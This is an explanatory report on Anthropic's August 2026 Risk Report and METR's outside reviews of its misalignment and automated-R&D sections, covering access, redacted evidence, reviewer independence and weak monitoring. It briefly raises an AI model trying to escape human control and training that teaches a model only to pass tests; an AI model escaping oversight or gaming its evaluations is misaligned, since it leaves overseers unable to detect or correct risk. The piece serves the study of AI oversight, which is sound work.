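Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low". The company's previous report had rated it "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not done so when the report came out. METR did review the report's section on misalignment, under a separate arrangement.

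METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

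The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

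This verdict is much less reassuring than "low risk" sounds. If a company's safety depends mostly on the limits of its models, it weakens as the models become more capable. The company would have to improve its safeguards before those limits disappeared, and METR doubted that Anthropic would notice in time if the risk grew.

The review also came late. It appeared on 20 October and covered models as they stood on 15 July, 97 days earlier. It could help Anthropic improve its next assessment, but it could not influence decisions the company had already made about those models.

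### More access, less public evidence

In October, Anthropic expanded METR's access and began giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese online newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*.

METR's next review used extensive private data to examine Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. METR had also reviewed the company's previous assessment of these risks, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may already have crossed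 the company's early warning threshold. This matters for where companies place reviews, because a threshold is only useful as a gate if someone notices when a model crosses it.

The public saw little of the new evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Experts can therefore remain unsure even with better access, and outsiders can't check their judgement when the evidence is withheld.

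Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. Its willingness to publish unwelcome conclusions is some evidence that these ties don't control its judgement, but a few critical reviews can't rule out subtler influence. The objection about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator, which METR lacks.

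A company's own checks can work well when the question is simple. Spotting the missed deadline that Anthropic reported in 2024 only required counting days. Anthropic's staff also found the missing test techniques, which took more expertise to spot. Neither finding depended on an outsider's access, though the public had to rely on Anthropic to disclose them. But in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The gap made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks look too optimistic.

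Checking whether a model would try to escape human control is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that companies don't make standard claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Training may only teach a model to do well on the available tests. Much of METR's work is therefore closer to expert judgement than to an audit. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop proper safety standards while the evidence stays hidden. On that view, Anthropic's cuts in November, besides making one review harder to verify, deprived other researchers of material they could have used to develop better tests.
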